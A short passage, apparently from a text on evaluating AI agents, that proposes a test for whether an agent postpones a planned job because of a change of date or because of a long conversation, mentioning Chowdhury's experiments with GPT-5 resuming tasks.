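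The tester would also need to rule out the effect of a long conversation, which made a large difference when Chowdhury had GPT-5 resume its tasks. The tester could give a fresh copy of the agent a short summary of the situation at date 2 and let it choose. If the fresh copy also postpones the job, even though the agent planned at date 1 to do it at date 2, the change of date is the more likely cause. If only the agent with the long conversation postpones it, the designer should check how the agent handles its records before concluding that its standard has changed.
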